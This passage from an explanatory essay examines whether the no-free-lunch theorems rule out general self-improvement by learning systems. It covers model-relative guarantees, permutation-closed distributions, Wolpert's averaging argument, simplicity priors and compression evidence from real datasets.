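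Someone who wants to prove that general self-improvement is impossible therefore has to defend a uniform distribution, or something close to it. In his 1996 paper, Wolpert instead puts the burden of proof on users of an algorithm, who must show that the true distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify both the uniform distribution and the assumption that learning situations have objective probabilities at all. Wolpert does not advocate the uniform distribution, but he points out in his 2021 paper that algorithms tie again if one averages over all possible distributions.

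### Algorithms that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also have a reply that does not depend on the distribution over problems. They point out that both theorems treat a learning algorithm as a rule that takes only data as input, which they call a data-only algorithm. Many standard methods also need a model, which is a set of candidate functions that the user considers reasonable for the task. Empirical risk minimization, for example, takes the data and a model, and returns the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that one can ask whether such a method makes good use of its model, but that it makes no sense to ask whether the method suits the world, since the user gives it a different model for each task.

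Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on a debate in philosophy. David Hume argued that all inference from past to future assumes that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this assumption without arguing in a circle. The philosopher Elliott Sober found an error in the argument. Every inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that every inference needs the same one. A doctor and an astronomer can each rely on what they know of their own field. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think machine learning works the same way, with the model containing the local assumptions.

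Relative to a model, mathematicians can prove that some methods are good. Suppose the model has |F| candidates, and the n training examples and all later cases come independently from the same source. Then the expected error of empirical risk minimization exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n).

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any source of examples. The opposite method, which returns the candidate with the most mistakes, comes equally close to the worst candidate.

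A similar guarantee covers a simple form of cross-validation that trains the methods on half of the data and scores them on the other half. With two methods and 10,000 examples, its expected error is within 0.8 percentage points of the better method's. The expected error of anti-cross-validation is at most 0.8 points below the worse method's, so it can never beat cross-validation by more than about 1.7 points. Cross-validation can beat anti-cross-validation by 100 points, as it does when the choice is between Wolpert's majority and anti-majority learners and the target is a constant function.

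Wolpert's use of off-training-set error does not explain how the two procedures can tie on average when cross-validation can win by so much and lose by so little. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006) showed that this error differs from the usual one by no more than the probability that a new case repeats a training input. They estimated limits on the difference for 17 standard data sets, at 95% confidence. The limit was below 0.17 for 11 of them, and it was 0.04 for a set of 4,177 abalone shells with no repeats. It was useless for data with many repeats, such as a set of 20,000 letter images, where it was 0.65. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally common, and fewer than a million examples, the expected difference is below one in a million.

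The uniform distribution explains this result. When there are many inputs, nearly every function looks like a series of coin flips, and all the candidates in a model of moderate size have an error close to 1/2. The best and worst candidates are then almost equally bad, so it hardly matters which one a method returns. Cross-validation's large wins on a few orderly problems are offset by anti-cross-validation's small wins on an enormous number of disorderly ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly prove that, where the guarantee for empirical risk minimization is tight, the opposite method can do better only if the model contains nothing much better than guessing. The guarantee does not apply to the contrary cook in the oatmeal example, because the hot, bright bowls never appear in training and so the later cases come from a different source.

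**Where the model comes from.** A guarantee relative to a model is only as useful as the model, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theory gives little help in choosing one. In their whole-number example, the straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a set of 361 functions, and so do the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each set contains a function that fits the three observations exactly, and since the sets are the same size, the guarantee is equally strong for both. The lines lead to good predictions and the cubics to poor ones if the true function is f₁(x) = x, and the reverse holds if it is the rival cubic f₂. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the related point that the worst-case theorem follows from the set of all functions being too flexible for any such guarantee. To get a guarantee, a user has to leave some functions out, and the mathematics does not determine which.

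Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that the choice of model needs its own justification, which will rest on earlier inferences that need justifying in turn. In their view this is Hume's old problem of induction, which the theorems do not make worse.

**Deep learning.** The reply is weakest for the systems people now have in mind when they discuss self-improvement. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so its model excludes very little. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that method and model are hard to separate here, because the training procedure favours some of the many functions that fit the data over others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) addresses this difficulty and discusses a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training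 labels almost perfectly, though there was nothing to learn and they did badly on new images. With real labels, the same networks did well on new images. The set of functions they can reach in training must therefore be very flexible, so a guarantee that relies on a small or inflexible model cannot explain why they succeed on real labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that any explanation has to assume that the functions that training favours work well on real tasks. They know of no theorem that establishes this in the way the classical theorems do for small models. So the model-relative reply succeeds for methods like cross-validation, but for deep learning it leaves open why this particular bias should suit the world, which is the question the no-free-lunch theorems raised.

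The reply assumes that somebody supplies the model. A self-improving system that also chooses its own models from its data is, taken as a whole, a data-only algorithm, so both theorems apply to it. The guarantees still cover each choice it makes from a fixed pool. If it scores 100 finished versions of itself on 10,000 fresh cases and keeps the top scorer, that version's expected error on further cases from the same source will be within about 1.5 percentage points of the best version's error. How good the best version is depends on the bias that produced the 100.

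## Which distributions over problems make all algorithms equal

Step 4 of the argument against self-improvement assumes that the distribution over problems is uniform, or near enough. A uniform distribution makes all search algorithms tie, but so do some others. Since 1997, computer scientists have worked out exactly which distributions produce a tie, so we can check how much step 4 assumes about the world.

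### Relabelling the inputs

Suppose somebody hides a single coin in one of the three boxes, chosen at random. Only the problems 100, 010 and 001 can occur, each with probability 1/3. This distribution is far from uniform over the eight problems, but every order of opening the boxes is equally good, because the coin is equally likely to turn up on the first, second or third try.

The set {100, 010, 001} is closed under permutation, meaning it contains the same functions after any relabelling of the inputs. Swapping the labels on boxes 1 and 2, for example, turns 100 into 010 and 010 into 100, and leaves 001 unchanged. The smaller set {100, 010} is not closed, because swapping labels 2 and 3 turns 010 into 001, which is not in the set. A player who knows that only 100 and 010 can occur should skip box 3, which always holds 0.

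In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that when every function in a set is equally likely and no other function can occur, all search algorithms perform equally on every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint (2004) recount this result in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. Like the original theorem, it assumes that algorithms never repeat a query and that the score depends only on the values they have seen.

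A closed set produces a tie because its values are like a well-shuffled pack of cards, dealt face down with one card on each input. A player who knows every card in the pack can work out which ones are left from those already turned over. But every arrangement of the remaining cards is equally likely, so no face-down card is a better choice than another. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) identifies this as the key to the theorem, which holds even if the searcher knows how many untested inputs have each value.

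### Problems with different probabilities

Igel and Toussaint extended the result to any distribution P(f). They group problems by their histogram, which records how many inputs take each value. In the box example the histogram is the number of coins, so there are four groups: one problem with no coins, three with one, three with two, and one with three. All search algorithms tie if and only if any two problems with the same histogram are equally likely. Problems in different groups can have different probabilities.

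For instance, suppose that all the boxes are empty 70% of the time, and that otherwise one random box holds a coin. The problem 000 then has probability 0.7, and the three one-coin problems have probability 0.1 each. Players A and B from the earlier example, who open two boxes in different orders, both find a coin 20% of the time. Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out in 1997 that algorithms tie when the values at different inputs are independent and follow the same distribution. If each box independently has a 10% chance of holding a coin, the probability of a problem depends only on its number of coins, so the condition is met.

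Each group contains every relabelling of a problem, all equally likely, so all algorithms tie on each group. They therefore tie on any weighted average of the groups, which completes one half of the proof.

For the other half, Igel and Toussaint show how to separate two algorithms whenever the condition fails. Take the earlier distribution, in which 010 has probability 1/2 and the other seven problems have probability 1/14 each. One player opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 and another in the order 1, 3, 2. A player scores only for seeing "empty, coin, empty". The first player sees this only on 010 and the second only on 001, so they score with probabilities 1/2 and 1/14. The same construction works for any two problems that have the same histogram but different probabilities.

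The scoring rule in this proof is artificial. When the condition fails, we know only that at least two algorithms differ on some measure, which may not be one anybody cares about. Igel and Toussaint therefore say that a failure offers the possibility of a "Free Appetizer", not a free lunch.

### A stricter condition for learners

Igel and Toussaint's condition is about search, and learners can differ even when it holds. If each box has an independent 10% chance of holding a coin, it does not matter which box a player opens next, but a learner that always predicts an empty box is right 90% of the time and one that always predicts a coin is right 10% of the time. The two constant functions on three boxes, 000 and 111, also form a set closed under permutation, so all search algorithms tie on it, but a learner that has seen one box can predict the other two perfectly.

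For learners to tie, every value must be equally likely at an unseen input, whatever the training data. If this holds for every training set that leaves out just one input, any two problems that differ at only one input must be equally likely. Since we can turn any problem into any other by changing one value at a time, the distribution over problems must be uniform.

A weaker requirement allows more distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Rao and colleagues found non-uniform distributions that also conserve generalization performance, as long as a certain symmetry remains. For example, if training always covers boxes 1 and 2, their contents can follow any pattern as long as a fair coin toss decides the contents of box 3.

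A world in which no search strategy is better than another may still contain a lot to learn. Step 4 therefore has to assume more about a system that makes predictions than about one that only searches.

### Counting the closed sets

In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint count the sets of problems that are closed under permutation. A closed set that contains one problem must contain every other problem with the same histogram, so each closed set is made up of whole groups of problems that share a histogram. With three boxes there are four groups, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets. The eight problems form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets in all, so about 6% are closed.

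In general, the number of groups is

G = C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 2^G − 1 non-empty closed sets, out of 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1 non-empty sets. The share of closed sets falls extremely fast as the number of inputs grows:

| Inputs, with two values each | Problems | Groups | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
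| 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 255 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 | 0.047% |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 511 | about 10⁷⁷ | about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |

The last row fits the oatmeal example, which has eight kinds of bowl. Igel and Toussaint give a figure below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for this case, but it does not follow from their formula. They show that a randomly chosen distribution P(f) has probability zero of meeting their condition. With three boxes, the three one-coin problems would have to be exactly as likely as each other, and so would the three two-coin problems.

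These counts are weaker evidence against step 4 than they seem, because they don't distinguish sets that are almost closed from sets that are far from closed. For example, removing one non-constant problem from the set of all 2^100 problems with 100 inputs and two values leaves a set that is not closed. But if scores lie between 0 and 1, the averages of any two algorithms on that set differ by less than 10⁻³⁰. Also, nobody draws the problems of engineering or science at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint themselves note that the absolute number of closed sets grows rapidly, and ask whether those might be the ones that matter in practice. To answer this, they examine the structure of real problems.

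### Nearby inputs with similar values

Suppose the three boxes stand in a row, and the values never decrease from left to right. Four problems are possible: 000, 001, 011 and 111. If they are equally likely, a first look finds a 1 three times out of four in box 3, but only one time out of four in box 1. The set is not closed under relabelling, because swapping boxes 1 and 3 turns 001 into 100, which decreases. Adding all the missing relabellings gives the full set of eight problems, on which every first look succeeds half the time.

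The advantage can be much larger with more points. With 1,023 points in a row, there are 1,024 non-decreasing functions with values 0 and 1. An algorithm that always checks the middle of the remaining range needs ten checks to find where the 1s begin. An algorithm that checks the points from left to right needs about 512 on average.

Igel and Toussaint prove that closure fails for a broad class of such constraints. They assume that some pairs of inputs are neighbours and others are not, as with squares on a map. For example, a set might contain all landscapes whose heights range from 0 to 1,000 metres and whose adjacent squares never differ by more than 50 metres. A relabelling can move the summit next to the lowest point, which creates a cliff of 1,000 metres. The new landscape breaks the 50-metre rule, so the set is not closed. The same argument works whenever the largest permitted step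 between neighbours is smaller than the full range of some function in the set.

They make a similar argument about local minima, points lower than all their neighbours. If the points are strings of 20 bits, and neighbours differ in one bit, a function can have as many as 524,288 local minima, half the total number of points. A function that is 1 when the string has an even number of ones and 0 otherwise reaches this maximum. A closed set that contains even one function that takes the values 0 and 1 equally often must also contain this one, though few people expect their own problem to be so jagged.

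Closure is thus incompatible with the usual reason for searching near a good solution, which is that its neighbours are likely to be good too. Streeter proved in 2003 that algorithms also stop performing equally when the distribution favours functions with shorter descriptions, rather than smooth ones. In Sroka's simulations with larger sets of inputs, the order in which an algorithm visited the inputs still mattered, and how much it mattered depended on the class of functions.

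### Hard problems next to easy ones

Even among simple problems, an algorithm that does well on one can fail on others. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001). For any problem that a search method solves efficiently, they construct many related problems on which it fails.

Jansen (2012) gives the exact statement in *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*. Consider problems on strings of n bits with N possible values, and allow an algorithm 2^(n/3) queries. If the problems may take one extra value, there are at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) of them on which the algorithm has probability at least 1 − 2^(−n/3) of missing the optimum.

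We can see why by taking strings of 60 bits and an algorithm with 2²⁰ queries, about a million.

1. Divide the 2⁶⁰ strings into 2⁴⁰ blocks of 2²⁰ strings each.
2. Run the algorithm on f. It can enter at most 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ blocks, so there is some block that it enters with probability at most 2²⁰/2⁴⁰, or about one in a million.
3. Change f at one string in that block, giving it a value better than any that f has.
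4. Until the algorithm enters the block, it sees exactly what it would have seen on f. It therefore misses the new optimum with probability of at least 99.9999%.

We could put the new optimum at any of about a million strings in the block. Describing the altered problem takes the description of f plus about 60 bits to specify the changed string. So there are about a million problems almost as simple as f on which the algorithm fails. The much larger number in the theorem comes from also changing the other values in the block.

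"Failure" here means missing the single best string. The algorithm still finds the old optimum of f almost as often as before, and any other method would also miss the new one unless something led it to the right block. The theorem shows that an algorithm that succeeds on one simple problem can fail on another of similar complexity, but it gives no reason to think that problems with this kind of hidden optimum are common in practice.

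### Infinite sets of inputs

The counting arguments all need finite sets. Auger and Teytaud (2007), in *Continuous lunches are free!*, studied infinite ones. They found that when the inputs form an endless list, such as the whole numbers, the natural extension of the theorem fails, but some non-trivial distributions still make all algorithms equal. For example, if an independent fair coin toss sets the value at each whole number, the next value is equally uncertain whichever new input the algorithm tries.

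Auger and Teytaud showed that the theorem does not hold on a continuous range of inputs. They model a random problem as a random process over the range, and its values are usually related in some way that an algorithm can use. In 2009, Rowe, Vose and Wright restated the theorem as a fact about symmetry, without probabilities, so that it applies to sets of any size. The two results are compatible, because a symmetry theorem can hold for infinite sets even if the random functions of interest lack the symmetry. Every problem on a computer is finite, so the practical question is whether nearby inputs have related values, as in the landscape example.

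### Wolpert's average over all distributions

According to Marshall and Hinton, the finding that realistic problems are very unlikely to satisfy closure led many researchers to conclude that the theorems have little practical importance. Wolpert disagrees, arguing that non-uniformity alone does not establish "anything whatsoever" about which search algorithm to use.

The non-decreasing functions illustrate his point. On those, it is best to look first at point 3. On the non-increasing functions (000, 100, 110 and 111), it is best to look first at point 1, and starting at point 3 succeeds only one time in four, which is worse than on the full set of eight problems. Both distributions are non-uniform, but they call for opposite choices, so knowing only that the problems have some structure is not enough to decide where to look first.

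Wolpert made this a theorem by averaging over all distributions P(f), each with the same weight, instead of over all problems. Algorithms again perform equally on average, so if one beats another under some set of distributions, it must lose by a corresponding amount under the rest. In his 1996 paper, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he concluded that the uniform distribution is "the average case" rather than a pathological exception. In his 2021 paper, he calls this result the main message of the no-free-lunch theorems, more important than the impossibility of inference under a uniform distribution.

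**Why the average is the uniform case again.** Let s(f, a) be the expected score of algorithm a on problem f. Under a distribution P, the algorithm's expected score is

Σ_f P(f) s(f, a).

Now average this over many distributions. The score s(f, a) does not depend on P, so the result is

Σ_f P̄(f) s(f, a),

where P̄(f) is the average probability that those distributions give to f. Averaging over distributions is thus the same as using one distribution, their mean. If every distribution has equal weight, the symmetry between problems makes the mean uniform. Wolpert's own proof relies on this step: he notes that the average probability must be the same for every f, and then applies the original theorem.

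In the example of the person with a favourite problem, the favourite has probability 1/2 and each of the other seven problems has probability 1/14. Player A succeeds with probability 6/7 if the favourite is one of the six problems on which A finds a coin, and with probability 3/7 if it is one of the other two. If all eight problems are equally likely to be the favourite, A's average success rate is (6 × 6/7 + 2 × 3/7)/8 = 3/4, the same as under the uniform distribution. The average probability of each problem is also the same as under the uniform distribution, since 1/8 × 1/2 + 7/8 × 1/14 = 1/8.

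Anyone who doubts that all problems deserve equal weight therefore has the same reason to doubt that all distributions do. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make this objection and call Wolpert's move to a higher level inconclusive. They also report his answer that a critic who says some distributions are more likely than others has only moved up another level, where the same mathematics applies. This is true, but averaging also applies at every level, so any number of levels of distributions over distributions reduces to a single mean distribution over problems. Search algorithms perform equally under that mean distribution only if it meets Igel and Toussaint's condition.

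Giving every distribution the same weight is also a strong assumption about how much structure to expect. Suppose each problem assigns one of two values to each of 100 inputs, which makes 2^100 problems, and compare any two algorithms with scores between 0 and 1. If we draw P(f) uniformly at random from all distributions, the difference between the algorithms' expected scores has a standard deviation of less than 10⁻¹⁵, because the random variations in the problems' weights almost cancel out. Igel and Toussaint showed that an exact tie between all algorithms has probability zero. A near tie between any given two, however, is almost certain. So nearly all the weight in Wolpert's average falls on distributions that give no noticeable reason to prefer either algorithm.

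The philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects to the uniform distribution on similar grounds. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, he observes that, with probability 1, no program can compute an infinite sequence of zeros and ones drawn from it. Schurz concludes that the distribution's proponents are certain from the start that the world is irregular. Wolpert replies in his 2021 paper that he isn't a proponent and uses the distribution only as a tool in his proofs.

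### Specifying the structure

Even after Wolpert's rejoinder, anyone who recommends an algorithm needs an assumption about the distribution over learning problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe two such assumptions that Giraud-Carrier and Provost distinguish in machine learning. The weak one is that the distribution is not uniform. The strong one is that we know the distribution, explicitly or implicitly, at least to a useful approximation. Only something like the strong assumption can support a recommendation, and the algorithm has to fit the structure that this assumption specifies.

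The specification can be quite loose, however. Suppose we know that the values in a row of three boxes either never decrease or never increase, with the two directions equally likely and the four functions within each direction equally likely. Whichever box a player opens first, it contains a 1 with probability 1/2, as under the uniform distribution. But with two looks, a player can exploit the structure without knowing its direction. Opening the boxes at both ends finds a 1 with probability 3/4, while opening the first two finds one with probability 5/8. The mean distribution gives 001 and 100 a probability of 1/8 each and 010 a probability of zero, so it violates Igel and Toussaint's condition.

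An algorithm's performance also does not depend on whether anybody can justify using it, since it may fit structure its designers have not identified. Step 5 is a claim about performance, and Wolpert's average over distributions does not establish it for the problems a self-improving system faces. The average does show that any proof that the next rewrite will help must assume something about those problems.

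## Learners that expect simple patterns, and whether real data have them

A learner can assume that its data contain some pattern without assuming which one. Yudkowsky argues, in a reply to Chollet that MIRI published in 2017, that such a learner can be general in every sense that matters in practice. He ranks four ways of predicting coin flips by how many kinds of patterned world each does well in.

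The narrowest learner is a fixed guess that gives heads a probability of 0.73 on every flip. No method predicts better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but the guess cannot adapt to any other coin. Laplace's rule of succession is broader. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next flip. It starts at 1/2, reaches 5/6 after four heads in a row, and gets close to 0.73 within a couple of hundred flips of the 73% coin. It would learn a 7% coin just as readily. But on the sequence HTTHTTHTT…, it settles at 1/3 for heads and never detects the repetition. People do detect it, so Yudkowsky ranks them third, above Laplace's rule. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that can learn any pattern a short computer program could generate, ranks highest.

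### The price of expecting a pattern

To compare these predictors we need a score. Logarithmic loss charges a predictor log₂(1/p) bits when it gave probability p to what then happened. A 50-50 guess costs one bit per flip, and a confident prediction costs almost nothing if it is right and a great deal if it is wrong. Laplace's rule treats every possible number of heads as equally likely, and every order of the same heads and tails as equally likely too. It therefore gives a particular sequence of n flips with h heads the probability

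1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, h)),

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to place h heads among n flips. For 1,000 flips, the total losses in bits are:

| Heads in 1,000 flips | 50-50 guess | Fixed guess of 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 454 | 10 |
| 730 | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 |

Laplace's rule uses about 990 fewer bits than the 50-50 guess if every flip is heads, and only about 4.7 more if exactly half are, which is the split the 50-50 guess assumes.

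The losses are small because they are spread over many sequences. A predictor can give more probability to some sequences only by giving less to others. Laplace's rule gives the sequence of 1,000 heads a probability of 1/1,001, compared with 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ under the uniform distribution. Each sequence with exactly 500 heads gets about 1/25 of its uniform probability, a loss of 4.7 bits.

These results don't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the theorems that make all learners equal don't cover logarithmic loss. Under the uniform distribution, guessing 50-50 every time has a lower expected logarithmic loss than any other predictor. Laplace's rule does better on only about 1% of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and averages 3.9 bits worse over all of them. If predictors only had to call heads or tails, and we counted the mistakes, they would all make 500 on average. The table shows how much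 worse a learner predicts when its bias doesn't fit the data.

Yudkowsky uses the same comparison to answer Chollet's thought experiment about a human brain in an octopus. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed guess, unable to learn to control any other body. Or it might be like a Laplace learner that starts as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner also begins with an estimate of 0.73 for the probability of heads, but after 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate has fallen to about 0.13, and it keeps falling toward 0.07. Built-in expectations of the second kind slow learning without limiting how much can eventually be learned. Yudkowsky considers it an empirical question which kind people have, and adds that people who could not move an octopus's arms by instinct might still learn to steer them from a console,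 as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

### Simplicity priors

The top of Yudkowsky's ranking depends on a definition of "pattern" that covers more than coins. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it in some fixed programming language. A million ones have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program 10 or more bits shorter than the string. The uniform distribution therefore assigns nearly all its probability to strings with no pattern that would make a much shorter program possible.

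A simplicity prior is a distribution that gives more probability to functions or sequences with shorter descriptions. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known one in 1964. Imagine feeding a computer a program made of random coin tosses. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a sequence x has the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. Short programs dominate the sum. Solomonoff induction starts from this prior and updates it on whatever it observes.

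Ebtekar and colleagues give a short argument for why such a method competes with every other predictor. A mixture that gives predictor i a weight wᵢ assigns any sequence at least wᵢ times the probability that predictor i does, so it is at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits worse than predictor i. With equal weights on the 50-50 guess and Laplace's rule, the mixture is at most one bit worse than the better of the two. Solomonoff induction amounts to a mixture of all programs, in which a program of length ℓ has a weight of about 2^(−ℓ). If Laplace's rule takes 300 bits to write down, Solomonoff induction is at most about 300 bits worse, even on a sequence of a billion flips. The guarantee is worthless on a sequence of 100 flips, where even the 50-50 guess is at most 100 bits worse than any other predictor.

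Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, take this as proof that general learning is possible. They argue that the method assumes the environment has some structure, without specifying which type.

### What the prior gives a learner

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence and sees the correct answer after each guess. But the no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning concern a learner that sees its training data once and must then label everything else. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether a simplicity prior also helps in that setting.

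Lattimore and Hutter first proved that expecting simple patterns helps a little. Their proof covers problems with two labels and a very large set of inputs, where the training data include all but a fixed number of the inputs. If every training label is 1, their learner predicts 1 for the remaining inputs. The probability of the function that is 1 everywhere stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are. Functions that are 1 on the training data but 0 somewhere else need a longer description, which has to specify where the 0s are, so their probability shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The learner is therefore nearly always right in this case. In all other cases it uses a rule that is wrong at most half the time on average. Its overall expected error is therefore below the 1/2 that every learner has under the no-free-lunch theorems, but perhaps only by a minute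 amount. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

Their second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training data. Suppose that there are n inputs, that a randomly chosen fraction θ of them are in the training data, and that the shortest program for computing the labels from the inputs has about K(f) bits. For small θ, large n and a set of inputs that is itself easy to describe, the learner's off-training-set error is at most roughly

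2K(f) / (θn).

With a million inputs, a tenth of them in the training data, and a labelling rule that takes 1,000 bits to write, the limit is 2%. For a patternless function, K(f) is about a million bits, so the limit is 2,000% and guarantees nothing. The learner does well on every kind of simple function without being told which kind to expect.

The result requires the training data to be chosen at random. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which each of the sixteen four-bit strings is labeled with its first bit. If a learner is trained only on the first eight strings in numerical order, every label it sees is 0. The simplest function that fits is 0 everywhere, which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If half the strings were instead chosen by coin toss, the learner would very probably find the rule, at least in a larger version of the example. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that any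 algorithm would do well with badly chosen training data, even if the simplicity prior were the true distribution over problems.

### What the prior gives a search

The gain is harder to determine in optimization. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give each function f a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)). Consider functions that are 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere. If the 1 is at the first input, a program of fixed length can describe the function. If it is at an input with no short description, the program must also specify the position, which takes about log₂|X| bits. The two functions have the same histogram but different probabilities once X is large enough, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition for all search algorithms to perform equally well on average. Everitt and colleagues prove that algorithms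 then differ even on the ordinary measure of how many queries they need to find the maximum.

They also prove limits on how much any algorithm can gain:

1. For any search program, write a second program that runs it on every possible function and prints one on which it finds the maximum last.
2. The second program is longer than the first by a fixed number of bits, however large the set of inputs. So this worst function is simple.
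3. The prior therefore gives the worst function a probability of at least c, where c depends on the length of the search program and not on |X|.
4. On that function the search makes |X| queries, so its average over all functions is at least c × |X|.

The expected number of queries thus grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as it does for blind search. But c can be extremely small. Everitt and colleagues put it on the order of 2^(−100) for a 100-bit search program, so the limit stays below one query until there are about 10³⁰ inputs. They call the result mainly of theoretical importance, and it leaves room for large differences between algorithms.

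A similar limit applies even to searches that no computer could carry out. Needle-in-a-haystack functions, which equal 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else, are all fairly simple. With a million inputs, it takes about 20 bits to specify the needle's position, compared with a million bits to specify a random two-valued function. Yet by Igel and Toussaint's formula, any search needs half a million queries to find the needle, averaged over all positions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone does not determine how hard a function is to optimize.

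The same functions are trivial for a learner, since one that predicts 0 everywhere is wrong about only one input in a million. A world of simple problems is therefore better for a system that improves by learning to predict than for one that searches blindly among designs, as in Yampolskiy's version of the argument. But a designer who can predict which designs will work is no longer searching blindly.

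### How far real data compress

These theorems matter only if real problems tend to have short descriptions. Nobody can calculate K(x) exactly, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used the program bzip2 to compress a large set of Amazon reviews and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, then shuffled each dataset and compressed it again.

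| Dataset | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (audio) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

If the reviews were drawn from the uniform distribution, the probability of compressing them this far would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of a billion. Shuffling removes the order of the data but keeps the frequency of each symbol, so the gap between the two columns comes from order. Order more than halves the compressed size of the text but reduces that of the audio by only 14%. A compressor designed for sound might reduce the audio further.

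Compressible inputs alone do not help a learner, since even the most orderly photographs could be labeled by coin toss. Goldblum and colleagues therefore compressed the labels too, using trained neural networks. If a network assigns high probability to the correct labels, they can be stored in few bits, but the network must be stored too. Even with the network included, the total was well below the size of the uncompressed labels for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

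They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which shows why this is impossible with random labels. Suppose a coin toss decides each of a million labels. With very high probability, no classifier that fits in 10,000 bits can shorten the list by more than about 1%. If one could, the classifier and the shortened list would together describe the labels in noticeably fewer than a million bits, and random labels almost never have such a short description. The theorem covers all such classifiers at once, including any that a self-improving program might write.

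**From compression to guarantees.** A short description also limits how far a model's performance can drop on new data. If a model has a description of K bits and n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is the guarantee for a fixed pool of candidates from the discussion of Sterkenburg and Grünwald, with a simplicity prior instead of equal weights. It holds for any true distribution over problems, as long as the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. If the prior does not suit the world, no short model will fit the training data, and the guarantee will still hold but won't be useful.

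To keep the formula's second term below 10 percentage points with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the model must compress to about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. Goldblum and colleagues start with small networks and train them along only 250 to 2,000 randomly chosen directions, so that a short list of numbers describes the result. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that Lotfi and colleagues used such methods in 2022 to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Random guessing among the dataset's ten classes would give an error of 90%.

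Goldblum and colleagues then gave networks designed for photographs tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, with each column turned into one pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the networks' main built-in assumption was wrong. They still predicted well, and the guarantee from compression came close to their actual error. The networks were specialized for one task but quite capable at another, contrary to what one would expect from Hoel's principle that adapting to one task handicaps a network elsewhere.

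*Overfitting has a limitation* offers another explanation of why networks that succeed on real labels fail on random ones, based on repetition in the data rather than simplicity. The number of examples that guarantees a small gap between training error and error on new data doesn't depend on the model, only on how widely the data are spread over possible cases. Replacing labels that the input determines with random labels from ten classes creates ten times as many possible cases, so the number of examples needed for the guarantee also rises tenfold. But that number must be large compared with the effective number of distinct cases, and photographs or long texts hardly ever repeat exactly. A learner that handles them must therefore rely on relations between different inputs.

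### Whether neural networks prefer simple patterns

Structure in the data helps only a learner whose bias fits it. Sterkenburg and colleagues left open why deep learning's bias should suit the world. Goldblum and colleagues propose that data tend to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward low-complexity patterns. They tested the claim about networks on language models.

They built number sequences from short formulas that apply addition, multiplication and whole-number division to the number 2 and the position i. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of its shortest formula. They then measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assigned to sequences of equal length. The probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior. Under a uniform distribution, it would have stayed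 constant. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

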